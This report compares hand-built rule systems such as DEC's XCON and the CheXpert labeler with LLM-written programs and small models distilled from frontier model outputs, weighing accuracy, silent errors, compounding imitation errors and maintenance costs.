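# Are hand-built rule systems ever more robust than small models distilled from frontier outputs?

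## What is being compared and what counts as robust

Software can automate a decision by following explicit instructions that a person can read, or by running a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s took the first approach, storing specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have changed both approaches. A developer can now ask a frontier model, one of the strongest of its day, for thousands of answers and train a small network to reproduce them, or ask the same model to write the readable program.

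This report compares three kinds of system. A *rule system* decides by explicit, readable conditions that people wrote. An *expert system* is a rule system that encodes a specialist's knowledge, and the famous commercial example is XCON, which configured computer orders. An *LLM-written program* is readable code that a large language model writes once and that then runs without calling the model. A *student* is a small network trained to imitate a stronger system, called the *teacher*, and this training is called *distillation*.

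### One task, built three ways

To build a rule system that sorts YouTube comments into spam and legitimate comments, someone would read a few hundred comments, notice that spam tends to contain links and pleas to subscribe, and write rules such as "if the comment has a web link and the word 'subscribe', mark it as spam." They would then add exceptions as they found mistakes.

*The ALCHEmist* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write the rules instead. The prompt contains a task description, the values the function should return, and the function's first line. For spam detection, the code must return 1 for spam, 0 for a legitimate comment and −1 when it cannot classify the comment. Returning −1 is called an *abstention*, and the case can then go to a person or another system. GPT-4 wrote short Python functions based on keywords and text patterns. The cost depends on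 the number of programs rather than the number of inputs. For one set of 7,569 medical documents, GPT-4 labels cost over $1,200, while ten GPT-4 programs cost $0.70.

Building a student means having the language model label the comments one at a time, then training a small network on those labels. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and a two-layer network as the student, which reached 87.1% accuracy on the YouTube comments. The same kind of network reached 89.1% when trained on the combined labels from ten programs that GPT-3.5 had written. On Yelp reviews, the network trained on the model's own labels did better, at 84.5% against 57.5% for the one trained on the programs' labels, probably because keywords identify spam more easily than they identify the mood of a restaurant review. Since all four figures are for trained networks, they compare two ways of producing training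 labels, using a teacher that is now long out of date, and don't show how the programs would have done on their own.

Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Program-as-Weights*. They used ten million examples from OpenAI's gpt-5.2 to train a network that turns a written description of a task into a small add-on for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, which then runs on a laptop. The small model classified 90.4% of the YouTube comments correctly with its add-on, against 52.8% with only a prompt and 95.2% for gpt-5.2. Zhang and colleagues argue that typos and changing formats routinely break hand-written rules, and they tested generated Python on 100 text tasks with four inputs each. The Python got all four inputs wrong on 33 tasks, and the small model got 63.6% of those 132 inputs right.

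This is evidence that a student can handle inputs that code cannot, but the comparison favored the network. The 132 inputs are those on which the Python failed completely, so the figure leaves out every input that the code got right and the network got wrong. The reference answers also came from gpt-5.2, the network's teacher. People working from the task descriptions agreed with those answers on 92 of 100 sampled examples.

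### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a set of inputs and a teacher model to answer them. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, describe the process for a filter that detects harmful requests to chatbots. They gathered about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. After scoring several candidates, they chose Llama Guard 3, an open safety model with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher. It sorted every prompt into seven categories of harm, and the team trained a range of much smaller models on those labels.

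Training then adjusts the student's weights to shrink a *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the standard loss for a task with a fixed set of classes. For one input it is

L = −log s(y) + λ · Σₖ t(k) · log( t(k) / s(k) )

where y is the correct class, s(k) and t(k) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The first term is large when the student gives the correct class a low probability. The second term is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and it grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much the teacher counts. If nobody knows the correct class, the first term drops out and the student has only the teacher to go by.

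The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single label. In Fang and colleagues' example, a teacher given a picture of a cat assigns 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. A student trained on these numbers also learns that the picture looks somewhat like a fox, which the label "cat" would not convey.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the paper that gave distillation its name, shows how much a teacher's probabilities can help a student model with unusual inputs. The teacher, a large network, misread 67 handwritten digits in a standard test. The student, a smaller network, misread 146 when trained on the labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010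 threes in the test, mostly because its bias term for the class "3" was too low. After they raised that term, the student read 98.6% of the threes correctly. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities assigned to 2s and 8s that looked like one by the teacher, which had trained on plenty of threes.

Student models often can't be trained on a frontier teacher's probabilities, because companies that sell access to closed models frequently hide them. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project that trained a language model for statistics, notes that developers then train on the teacher's final text alone. In the formula, t(k) becomes 1 for the teacher's answer and 0 for everything else, and the second term becomes −log s(teacher's answer). Training therefore counts the teacher's answer as correct even when it is wrong.

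For the same reason, the final step, testing, needs labels that don't come from the teacher. If the teacher supplies them, a student that copies all its errors scores 100%, because the test measures only agreement with the teacher. da Cruz Filho and colleagues therefore scored everything on 6,361 prompts labeled independently of the teacher, including 600 harmless prompts, many of which look harmful. Their smallest text-generating student wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the teacher. Students and teacher performed equally well on adversarial prompts, within the margin of error, but the teacher did better on a cleaner reference set.

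### Who does the teaching

Few experiments compare hand-built rules with a small model distilled from a frontier language model. Most involve some other kind of teacher, which affects how far their results apply to models distilled from frontier outputs.

| Teacher | Example | Bearing on students of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier language model | gpt-5.2 answering text tasks | Direct |
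| Larger network | A big digit reader teaching a small one | Good on similar tasks, though the teacher is narrower and usually reveals its probabilities |
| Search or decision table | A chess program looking many moves ahead; a table of advice for pilots | Partial: the teacher answers any query consistently, so researchers can count copying errors exactly |
| Human demonstrations | Recordings of people steering a robot arm | Partial: demonstrations are few and uneven, and asking for more is expensive |
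| None (reinforcement learning) | A network that improves by trial and error against a score | Weak: the network imitates nobody |

The last row needs care because such networks are often used to represent neural networks in general. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models write and revise control programs for 27 simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best set of programs averaged 0.728 and the best reinforcement-learning networks averaged 0.656. This is little evidence about distilled students, which start from a competent teacher's answers. Confusingly, Zheng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both call the writing of such programs distillation, although no student network is involved.

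### Five meanings of "robust"

"Robust" can refer to any of five properties, and a system can have some but not others.

Robustness can mean accuracy on edge cases, which are rare or unusual inputs that the designers or the training data barely covered, such as a spam comment written half in emoji. Because edge cases are rare, a system can fail on nearly all of them and still have high overall accuracy.

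*Accuracy under distribution shift.* A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was built or trained on and those it meets in use. If spammers switch from links to phone numbers, for example, messages that were once rare become common. Rules and networks can both fail here by relying on a coincidence. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a program to tell land birds from water birds, it wrote one that compares the amounts of green and blue in the photograph. That program will mistake a duck on a lawn for a land bird. Anyone who reads the code can see why, but the same flaw in a network would not be visible from reading its weights.

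A robust system makes few *silent errors*, which are incorrect answers with no sign that anything is wrong. A crash or an abstention is a nuisance, but somebody notices it.

*Resistance to adversaries* is how well a system handles inputs chosen to make it fail. The average failure rate doesn't measure this, because an adversary needs only one trick that works reliably. A spammer who guesses a filter's keyword list can evade the filter by changing a letter in each word. A network has no list to guess, though an attacker can still try variations until one gets through.

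*Ease of repair* is how long it takes to fix a known failure and what else the fix breaks. Huang and colleagues point out that people can correct code directly, whereas a small change in the definition of spam means paying for the language model to label the entire dataset again. But retraining is not always necessary. Hinton and colleagues repaired their digit reader by changing one number, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues can adjust how readily their filter flags each category without changing its weights. A rule is easy to edit in a list of twenty but may be much harder to edit in a list of thousands.

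### When errors compound

Sorting comments is a one-shot job, in which a mistake on one comment has no effect on the next. A system that drives a car is a *policy*, which chooses an action for each situation, and each action changes what the system sees next. Imitators have a particular weakness in *closed-loop tests*, which include this feedback.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly a student's mistakes can compound. Suppose a student picks the wrong action in a fraction e of the situations its teacher encounters, the task lasts T steps, and the penalty at each step is at most 1. The chance of a first mistake at each step is about e. After that mistake, the student may face a situation that no training example covered, such as a car drifting towards the kerb when the teacher never drifted. In the worst case, it then incurs the full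 penalty at every remaining step. A first mistake at step one adds a penalty of T, one at step two adds T − 1, and so on, so the expected extra penalty is about e × T(T + 1)/2, which is never more than e × T².

With an error rate e of one in a thousand and a task of T = 100 steps, mistakes that did no lasting harm would lead to 0.1 failed steps on average, while the bound allows 10. Making the task ten times longer raises the bound a hundredfold, to 1,000, which is failure at every step. The total cannot exceed the number of steps, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and e × T².

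The bound describes a worst case, although *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems that reach it. The paper also proposes a remedy called DAgger, in which the student acts, the teacher states what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the student trains again on the enlarged set of examples. If the teacher could recover quickly from a student's mistake, the extra loss then grows only in proportion to T. The paper tests DAgger on a racing game with a human teacher and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the teacher. DAgger requires a teacher that can keep answering questions, so it suits a language model or a planner better than a human, who gets tired.

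Theorists have since narrowed down when the problem arises. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the length of the task need not matter if the student trains with the logarithmic loss (the −log term in the formula above), can represent the teacher's policy and uses the same weights at every step, and if the total reward stays within a fixed range. Two later papers describe cases where length does matter. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that if the teacher itself errs at random, the number of recorded demonstrations needed to match an error-free teacher can grow exponentially with the task's length. Asking the noisy teacher what to do in the situations the student reaches avoids this. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025)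 found that when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force in a robot's joint, the errors of a simple, smooth student can grow exponentially even in a system that damps disturbances on its own. Sufficiently varied demonstrations and committing to several actions at a time both help.

Compounding errors seem to do less harm in practice than in the worst case. In the robot-learning experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), they played a significant part only with the smallest training set, of 100 demonstrations. The worst-case bound does not apply to a hand-written driving program, because the program has no teacher to deviate from, but it still has the same gap if its author never considered a car near the kerb.

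### An invented example

The invented numbers below show how two meanings of robust can favour different systems on the same data. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, 9,500 ordinary and 500 unusual. An LLM-written program is right on 99% of the ordinary inputs and wrong on the rest. On the unusual inputs, it is right on 40%, wrong on 10%, and abstains on 50%. A distilled student model is right on 99.6% of the ordinary inputs and 70% of the unusual ones, and it never abstains. The right half of the table repeats the calculation with 2,000 unusual inputs, as after a distribution shift.

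| | Program, 500 unusual | Student, 500 unusual | Program, 2,000 unusual | Student, 2,000 unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9,605 | 9,812 | 8,720 | 9,368 |
| Abstentions | 250 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Silent errors | 145 | 188 | 280 | 632 |
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 98.1% | 87.2% | 93.7% |

The student is more accurate, the program makes fewer silent errors, and the shift widens both gaps. Which system is preferable depends on how much harm a silent error does compared with a check. In the first mix, the program makes 43 fewer silent errors but sends 250 cases to a person to check, so it is preferable only if a silent error does more than about 5.8 times the harm of a check. After the shift, it makes 352 fewer silent errors and sends 1,000 cases to be checked, which lowers the break-even point to about 2.8. With fewer than about 290 unusual inputs in 10,000, the student would also make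 fewer silent errors, since it does better on ordinary inputs.

The comparison is a little unfair to the student, because a network doesn't have to answer every case. It produces a probability with each answer, so its owner can set a *confidence threshold* and send cases that fall below it to a person. Suppose the threshold sends 250 of the first 10,000 cases to a person, as many as the program does. If the student's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, those 250 would contain about five of its 188 errors, leaving 183 silent errors. If they contained 43 errors, the student would match the program's 145 silent errors, and its accuracy would fall to the program's 96.1%. With more than 43, it would do better than the program on both measures.

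So about 17% of the withheld answers must be wrong, roughly nine times the student's overall error rate. That is a moderate requirement if confidence tracks correctness, and Fang and colleagues report evidence that distillation improves the match between the two. After the shift, 352 of 1,000 withheld answers must be wrong, with a threshold tuned on the old inputs. The student's probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes it has, so a new kind of input that fits none of them can still get a high score. Similarly, the program returns −1 only where its code specifies abstention, so a spam comment that matches none of its patterns may pass as legitimate.

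## The XCON expert system and the cost of maintaining rules

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker, let each customer choose parts from a long list, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked essential parts, and others combined incompatible parts. Employees called technical editors caught these mistakes and drew up assembly instructions for the technicians. DEC had already failed three times to automate the job with conventional programs when John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took it on in December 1978. He built a rule system, first called R1 and later XCON. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON was for several years the only commercial example available to companies that wanted to evaluate expert systems.

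### How XCON applied its rules

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes a version with 772 rules for a single model, the VAX-11/780. Of these, 480 dealt with configuring the machine, and the rest did chores such as counting parts and printing diagrams. One of the 480, reworded, goes like this:

> IF the current task is assigning power supplies
> and a cabinet holds a unibus adaptor (a board that links the processor to peripheral devices) in a known position
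> and the cabinet has room for a power supply to serve that position
> and the order includes an unused power supply
> and an unused H7101 regulator,
> THEN install the power supply and the regulator.

XCON used *forward chaining*, which starts from the known facts and applies rules that fit them until no rule fits. The initial facts are the parts on the order. In each cycle, an interpreter finds every rule whose conditions all hold, picks one and carries out its action, which changes the facts for the next cycle. When one matching rule is a special case of another, the interpreter picks the special case.

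Suppose a cabinet holds a unibus adaptor and the order includes a spare power supply but no regulator. A general rule that installs a power supply for any type of board applies. So does a more specific rule that adds a regulator to the order if the board is a unibus adaptor and there is no regulator. The specific rule runs first. In the next cycle the regulator exists, so the rule shown above applies and takes precedence over the general rule. Without the two rules about unibus adaptors, the general rule would have installed the power supply without its regulator and given no warning.

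Across 20 sample orders, the average order had 88 components and took about 850 cycles, not counting those that produced the printout.

### What the experts left out

By April 1979, McDermott had about 250 rules, enough to configure simple orders correctly. He guessed that the program had half the knowledge it needed. In *The Formative Years* (1981), he recalls with some surprise that five months later it had about 750 rules.

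The experts could list the steps and what they normally did at each one, but they could not list the exceptions on demand. When McDermott pressed them, they assured him that nothing was missing. Then they saw the program's output and asked how it could have done such a thing. The missing condition usually seemed obvious once stated. Getting knowledge out of people takes longer than writing it down as rules, a difficulty that builders of expert systems came to call the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*.

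XCON also needed many rules for exceptions. In the 20 sample orders, about a third of the rules fired every time and another third never fired. A mistake in one of those unused rules could go unnoticed for months before an order exposed it.

DEC tested the program in late 1979 by having six experts check its work on 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human configurers didn't bother to work out. McDermott corrected the rules, and in the next 300 or so orders the experts rejected nine configurations, or about 3%. XCON went into regular use in January 1980.

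The results were worse in the factories, where staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders between May and December 1980. The causes divided fairly evenly among wrong part descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and complaints that turned out to be mistaken. So wrong or missing rules affected roughly 16% of orders, and faults in XCON's rules or data affected about 24%. McDermott attributed the problems to the program having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The 3% and the 24% are not strictly comparable, because his team rewrote the program in between and more factories started using it. Still, the test with experts was a poor guide to the system's performance on later orders.

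XCON did improve. Histories often credit it with processing 80,000 orders by 1986 and with an accuracy of 95 to 98%. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that XCON configured over 97% of the orders DEC received for VAX-11 systems. That figure is the share of orders it handled, not its accuracy, since an order can go through the system and still come out wrong. *Expert Systems* also reports that XCON's configurations were more accurate and more consistent than the technical editors' work.

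Estimates of XCON's savings range from $25 million to $40 million a year. The higher figure is from DEC, according to course notes from the University of Auckland. Neither figure comes with an outside audit, and DEC staff wrote much of the record, including the ten-year retrospective *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989). Bobrow and his co-authors, who did not work for DEC, also judged XCON well worth its cost, which by then included more than 50 person-years of development.

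### Why upkeep became the main cost

Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance "probably represents the largest cost" of an expert system. He counted extending the system and adding knowledge as maintenance, along with fixing bugs. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day.

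| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

By 1989 XCON had more than 10,000 rules, partly because DEC's products kept changing. Of the first 2,500 or so rules that DEC and Carnegie Mellon added to the original system, Bobrow and colleagues attribute about 35% to new types of computer and 15% to new duties such as laying out cables. The other half refined what XCON already did. A small distilled model would also have had to handle the new computers and duties, so only part of this maintenance work is specific to rules.

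Maintaining the rules also required people with an unusual skill. In 1980 DEC set up a group of 12: a manager, three people to collect data on parts, five to maintain and develop the program, and three to manage how the factories used it. The five programmers each needed about three months to learn the rule language. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over a system of about 1,000 rules. DEC later trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

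Maintenance also depends on how rules interact, and McDermott was optimistic about this in 1980. To correct a mistake, he copied the rule responsible and added a condition to the copy. Because he had grouped the rules by subtask, side effects rarely spread. Large additions also went smoothly. When a factory asked for a second configuration that left out any part whose prerequisites were missing from the order, about 50 new rules were enough, with almost no change to the old ones.

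But exceptions to the same rule can conflict. Suppose a new cabinet needs its power supplies mounted differently, and someone adds a special rule for it. A unibus adaptor in that cabinet now matches two special rules, one about the regulator and one about the mounting. Neither is a special case of the other, so the interpreter falls back on a tie-breaker that has nothing to do with the hardware. Each rule is correct on its own, but the person who adds the second has to know that the first exists.

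Adding rules one at a time also left XCON with duplicates and roundabout methods. When McDermott's team rewrote the program in 1980, they needed only two-thirds as many rules, even though the new version did more. The rewrite took about four person-months, and McDermott expected more rewrites to follow. By 1987 the system still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential before that work was finished, so their paper does not measure what the redesign saved.

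### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton, an Australian computer scientist, devised a method of maintaining rules called *ripple-down rules*. He designed it around the fact that experts are bad at listing exceptions in advance but good at saying why a particular answer is wrong. Existing rules stay unchanged, and each correction becomes an exception attached to the rule that gave the wrong answer. The system stores each exception with the case that prompted it.

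In an invented example, a laboratory uses a rule system to add comments to thyroid tests. The first rule adds the comment "suggests an overactive thyroid" if the hormone TSH is low. The system stores this rule with the patient who prompted it, Ms. A, who takes no medication. Later, Mr. B's result also shows low TSH, but the pathologist rejects the comment because Mr. B takes thyroxine for an *underactive* thyroid and his dose is probably too high. The system lists the differences between the two patients, and the pathologist selects Mr. B's use of thyroxine as the relevant one. The new rule, "if the patient takes thyroxine, comment that the dose may be too high," goes underneath the first, and the computer tries it only when the first rule has fired.

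Ms. A's comment cannot change, because the new condition is false for her. Comments for patients with normal TSH cannot change either, because their cases never reach the exception. If Ms. C then has low TSH while taking thyroxine after thyroid cancer, the pathologist adds an exception to the exception, because doctors often keep TSH low on purpose in such patients.

This is close to what McDermott did when he copied a rule and added a condition, but here the exception can take effect in only one place, and the stored case shows the pathologist which features could justify it. A person who understands thyroid tests but has never programmed can therefore maintain the rules. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton et al., 2006) describes one pathology laboratory that added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while the system interpreted six million cases, which is about 550 rules a month, or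 one for every 375 cases.

The method also has drawbacks. An exception applies only where somebody attached it, so people may have to add the same one under several rules. An old case that nobody stored may get a new, wrong comment if it shares the chosen feature. Corrections start only when somebody notices an error, so a pathologist who no longer reads the comments can't improve the rules.

### What coding agents change

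Coding agents, language models that write, run and revise programs with little supervision, have made large rewrites far cheaper than they were in DEC's day. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. One engineer supervising Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, by Engineer's Codex (November 2026), reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

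That price does not apply to XCON's rules, because both projects started from a program that already worked. Anyone unsure of the right output for some input could run the old version to find out. If the program also has a test suite (a collection of inputs with known correct outputs), an agent can make a change, run the tests, read the failures and try again without asking anyone.

XCON had no working predecessor, and much of the knowledge it needed was not written down. Checking those first 50 orders took the six experts about 58 hours, mostly at a rate of one hour per order. An agent could have done McDermott's rewrite, merged duplicate rules and searched for pairs of conflicting exceptions, but it could not have learned that a unibus adaptor needs an H7101 regulator without a manual or an expert. Missing knowledge is less of a problem for tasks such as spam filtering, where a language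 model's training data already describes most of the exceptions.

Agents can also repeat the pattern that made XCON hard to change. Orlanski had two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, extend programs in stages. On one long task, a tool for analyzing digital circuits, the work was perfect through the third stage. After that, mistakes in areas such as input checks and output formats persisted because each stage built on the earlier code. Opus 4.6 left 174 duplicated lines per thousand, and GPT-5.3 Codex left 116. Newer models have since replaced both. The remedy is the same as for human programmers, which is to use tests that catch a mistake at the stage where it enters.

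The easiest way to prepare a rule system for an agent is to keep every corrected case with its right answer. Ripple-down rule systems do this routinely, and DEC's problem reports could have served the same purpose.

### Keeping a student current

No one has to track how thousands of rules interact in a student network, but it goes out of date just as quickly as XCON. When DEC launched a new disk drive, someone had to add a description of it to XCON, about eight properties on average, and perhaps a few rules. To update a student network, the team would have to collect or invent orders that include the drive and get correct configurations for them. A frontier model may have finished training before the drive existed, so it could supply these configurations only if it had the drive's specifications. If the change also affected old parts, many of the old labels would be wrong and need replacing.

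Labels are no longer the main expense. Huang and colleagues' GPT-4 labels for medical documents cost about 16 cents each, and relabeling the whole set monthly would cost about $14,400 a year, less than an engineer's salary.

Retraining, by contrast, adjusts weights that the network also uses for other inputs, so a student trained only on orders with the new drive can get worse at orders without it. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual precaution is to mix old examples with new ones, which means keeping the old data and checking that its labels are still correct. Small repairs, such as Hinton and colleagues' change to a single number, avoid retraining but work only when the network has already learned what the task requires.

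The next step is retesting. A ripple-down exception can alter the answers of only one rule, and the maintainer who adds it can identify that rule. The effects of retraining a network can't be isolated this way, so the team has to rerun the full set of old cases and look for answers that used to be right. Running the cases takes almost no effort. It is harder to collect enough of them, with labels that don't come from the teacher, and to cover rare cases well enough to notice when one is lost. A student model therefore needs much the same file of checked cases as an agent repairing rules, and needs it after every update.

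No neural network competed with XCON, so the comparison has to rest on arithmetic. Suppose a student model imitated XCON one step at a time and got one step in a thousand wrong, independently of the others. Over 850 steps, about 57% of orders would contain at least one mistake. To get 97% of orders entirely right, the model could make no more than about one mistake in 28,000 steps. This calculation would not apply to a model that produced the whole configuration at once. In either case, a short set of rules could check the finished configuration against limits on power, space and slots and send any order that broke them to a technical editor.

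## Labelling radiology reports: written rules and small language models

After looking at a chest X-ray, a radiologist dictates a report, usually with a *Findings* section that describes the image in detail and a shorter *Impression* that gives the conclusions. Training a network to read X-rays takes thousands of labeled images, and the reports are the cheapest source of labels. A labeling program takes a list of findings, such as pneumonia, a fracture or an enlarged heart, and marks each one as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned in the report. "Uncertain" means that the radiologist expressed doubt, not that the program abstained.

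Researchers first wrote rules for this task, then trained small models partly on the rules' output, and later trained a model on GPT-4's output. They have scored all three against radiologists' labels, so this task offers the closest thing to a direct test of rules against distilled models.

Labeling errors also spread to other systems. One rule system labeled both CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford, and MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, which together hold about 600,000 images. Image networks such as those in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* then train on those labels. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, the rule-made labels of another large dataset, ChestX-ray14, were significantly less accurate than its creators had reported.

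### The CheXpert rules

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a labeler that works in three stages. It first searches the Impression section for phrases on a long list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention by trying three sets of rules in order, the first for uncertainty, the second for negation and the third for uncertainty again. The first rule that matches determines the class, and a mention that matches no rule counts as present. Like the earlier *NegBio* (2017), the labeler uses rules based on the grammatical dependencies between words rather than the distance between them. Finally, it combines the mentions, with one "present" outweighing everything else and "uncertain" outweighing "absent".

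The order of the rules matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall). One negation rule marks a finding as absent wherever a report excludes it, which would be wrong here. The labeler tries a rule for "cannot exclude" first, so it correctly marks the pneumothorax as uncertain.

*CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture," which the rule-based labeler misreads. No negation rule matches the way this sentence mentions the fracture, so the labeler marks a fracture as present by default. The labeler can also miss a finding because of a gap in its phrase list, which contains "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" alone. It therefore finds no mention of an enlarged heart in "Heart is mildly enlarged." It gives no warning of either error.

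The usual score for this task is F1, which combines *precision* (the share of a program's marks that are correct) with *recall* (the share of true cases that it marks). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so 90% precision and 70% recall give about 79 out of 100. Papers average F1 over findings and labels in different ways, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

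Irvin and colleagues tested the rules on 1,000 Stanford reports, none from patients whose reports had been used in development. Pooled over all findings, F1 was 96.9 for detecting mentions of findings, 95.2 for classifying them as absent and 84.8 for classifying them as uncertain.

### CheXbert

Smit and colleagues trained a network called CheXbert to do the same job, starting from a version of BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters. They first trained it to reproduce the CheXpert rules' labels on 190,460 Stanford reports, much as Huang and colleagues trained networks on labels from LLM-written programs. They then trained it on about 750 reports labeled by radiologists, along with a paraphrase of each report made by machine-translating it into German and back.

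The test set was 687 reports from the Boston hospital.

| Labeler | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| CheXpert rules | 74.3 |
| BERT trained on radiologists' labels only | 70.5 |
| BERT trained on the rules' labels only | 75.5 |
| BERT trained on the rules' labels, then radiologists' | 77.5 |
| CheXbert (also uses paraphrases and a BERT trained on medical text) | 79.8 |
| A second radiologist | 80.5 |

CheXbert beat the rules by 5.5 points and came within a point of the radiologist. The largest gains were for pneumonia (15.1 points) and fractures (12.0). CheXbert started from a model trained on medical text that included notes from the Boston hospital, which might have made the test easier, but a version that started from ordinary BERT and also used the paraphrases scored 79.5.

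In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, Abdullah and Kim (2025) later fine-tuned a GPT-type model on experts' labels and tested it on 687 Boston reports. The model did significantly better than the rules but did not differ significantly from CheXbert.

Distillation alone made little difference to overall accuracy. The network trained only on the rules' labels got eight more of the 9,618 labels right than the rules did. It was right more often on absent and uncertain findings and less often on present ones. It recognized "cariomegaly" as a misspelling of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), which the rules missed, and it read the sentence about the bony fracture correctly. But it made mistakes that the rules did not, such as marking "mild cardiomegaly" as uncertain.

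The student also inherited other errors from the rules. The CheXpert phrase list omits "jugular introducer", a tube placed in a neck vein, so both the rules and the student failed to record a medical device. Both also marked a device as present after reading "interval removal of PICC lines", and pneumonia as present where the report called it "completely resolved". A student can apparently correct its teacher when the teacher handles similar phrases inconsistently but labels most of them correctly. If the teacher makes the same error every time, the training data contains no correct examples to learn from. CheXbert got all three right after training on the radiologists' labels, so a few hundred independently labeled reports can remove some inherited errors.

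### CheX-GPT

In *CheX-GPT*, Gu, You and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, a frontier model at the time, as the teacher, whereas neither of CheXbert's teachers was a language model. They gave GPT-4 each report with 20 worked examples and asked it to list the abnormalities. Hand-written rules then mapped its answers to 13 categories, counting a "mass" as a nodule, for example. The team labeled 50,000 Boston reports this way, chosen partly by keyword so that rare findings such as fractures would appear often enough for the student to learn them. The student, also called CheX-GPT, has the same design as CheXbert and started from its weights. It uses only two labels, present and not present, and counts doubtful findings as present.

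CheX-GPT's teacher was a language model combined with a small rule system, and the mapping rules made it considerably more accurate. When GPT-4 did the mapping itself, its average F1 on the Findings sections fell from 90.4 to 80.3. It recorded, for example, "interval resolution of right pleural effusion" as a current effusion (fluid around the lung).

Gu and colleagues had radiologists label 500 more reports from the same hospital. In the ten categories that all the labelers share, CheX-GPT scored 90.4 on Findings and 92.8 on Impressions, compared with 90.3 and 92.2 for GPT-4. The CheXpert rules scored 76.5 and 79.6 in the main comparison.

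Two choices widen that gap. The main comparison counts only the older labelers' "present" labels, although the test set treats doubtful findings as present. The categories also differ. Gu and colleagues count a blunted costophrenic angle (the corner between the diaphragm and the ribs) as a pleural lesion, but the older labelers do not. The table shows how these choices change the scores on Impressions, the section the CheXpert rules were written for. The last row is recalculated from the scores for each category.

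| Average F1 on Impressions | CheXpert rules | CheXbert | CheX-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older labelers' "uncertain" counted as not present | 79.6 | 79.9 | 92.8 |
| "Uncertain" counted as present | 84.2 | 84.8 | 92.8 |
| The same, without pleural lesions | 88.2 | 89.1 | 93.1 |

The rules' deficit shrinks from 13 points to 5. On Findings, the same two changes reduce it from 14 points to about 9. Dropping a category in which the rules did badly favours them, since some of those errors may be real. But definitions differ in other categories too, for example on whether a rib deformity counts as a fracture.

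Some of the remaining gap comes from plain misreadings. Both older labelers missed the atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) in "no effusion and mild bibasilar atelectasis", and both marked an effusion as present in "Resolved right pleural effusion." CheX-GPT got both right. Its three lowest-scoring categories on Findings were also GPT-4's three lowest: nodules, fluid in the lungs, and a widened outline of the heart and central chest. CheX-GPT may have inherited these weaknesses from GPT-4, or these findings may simply be harder to label.

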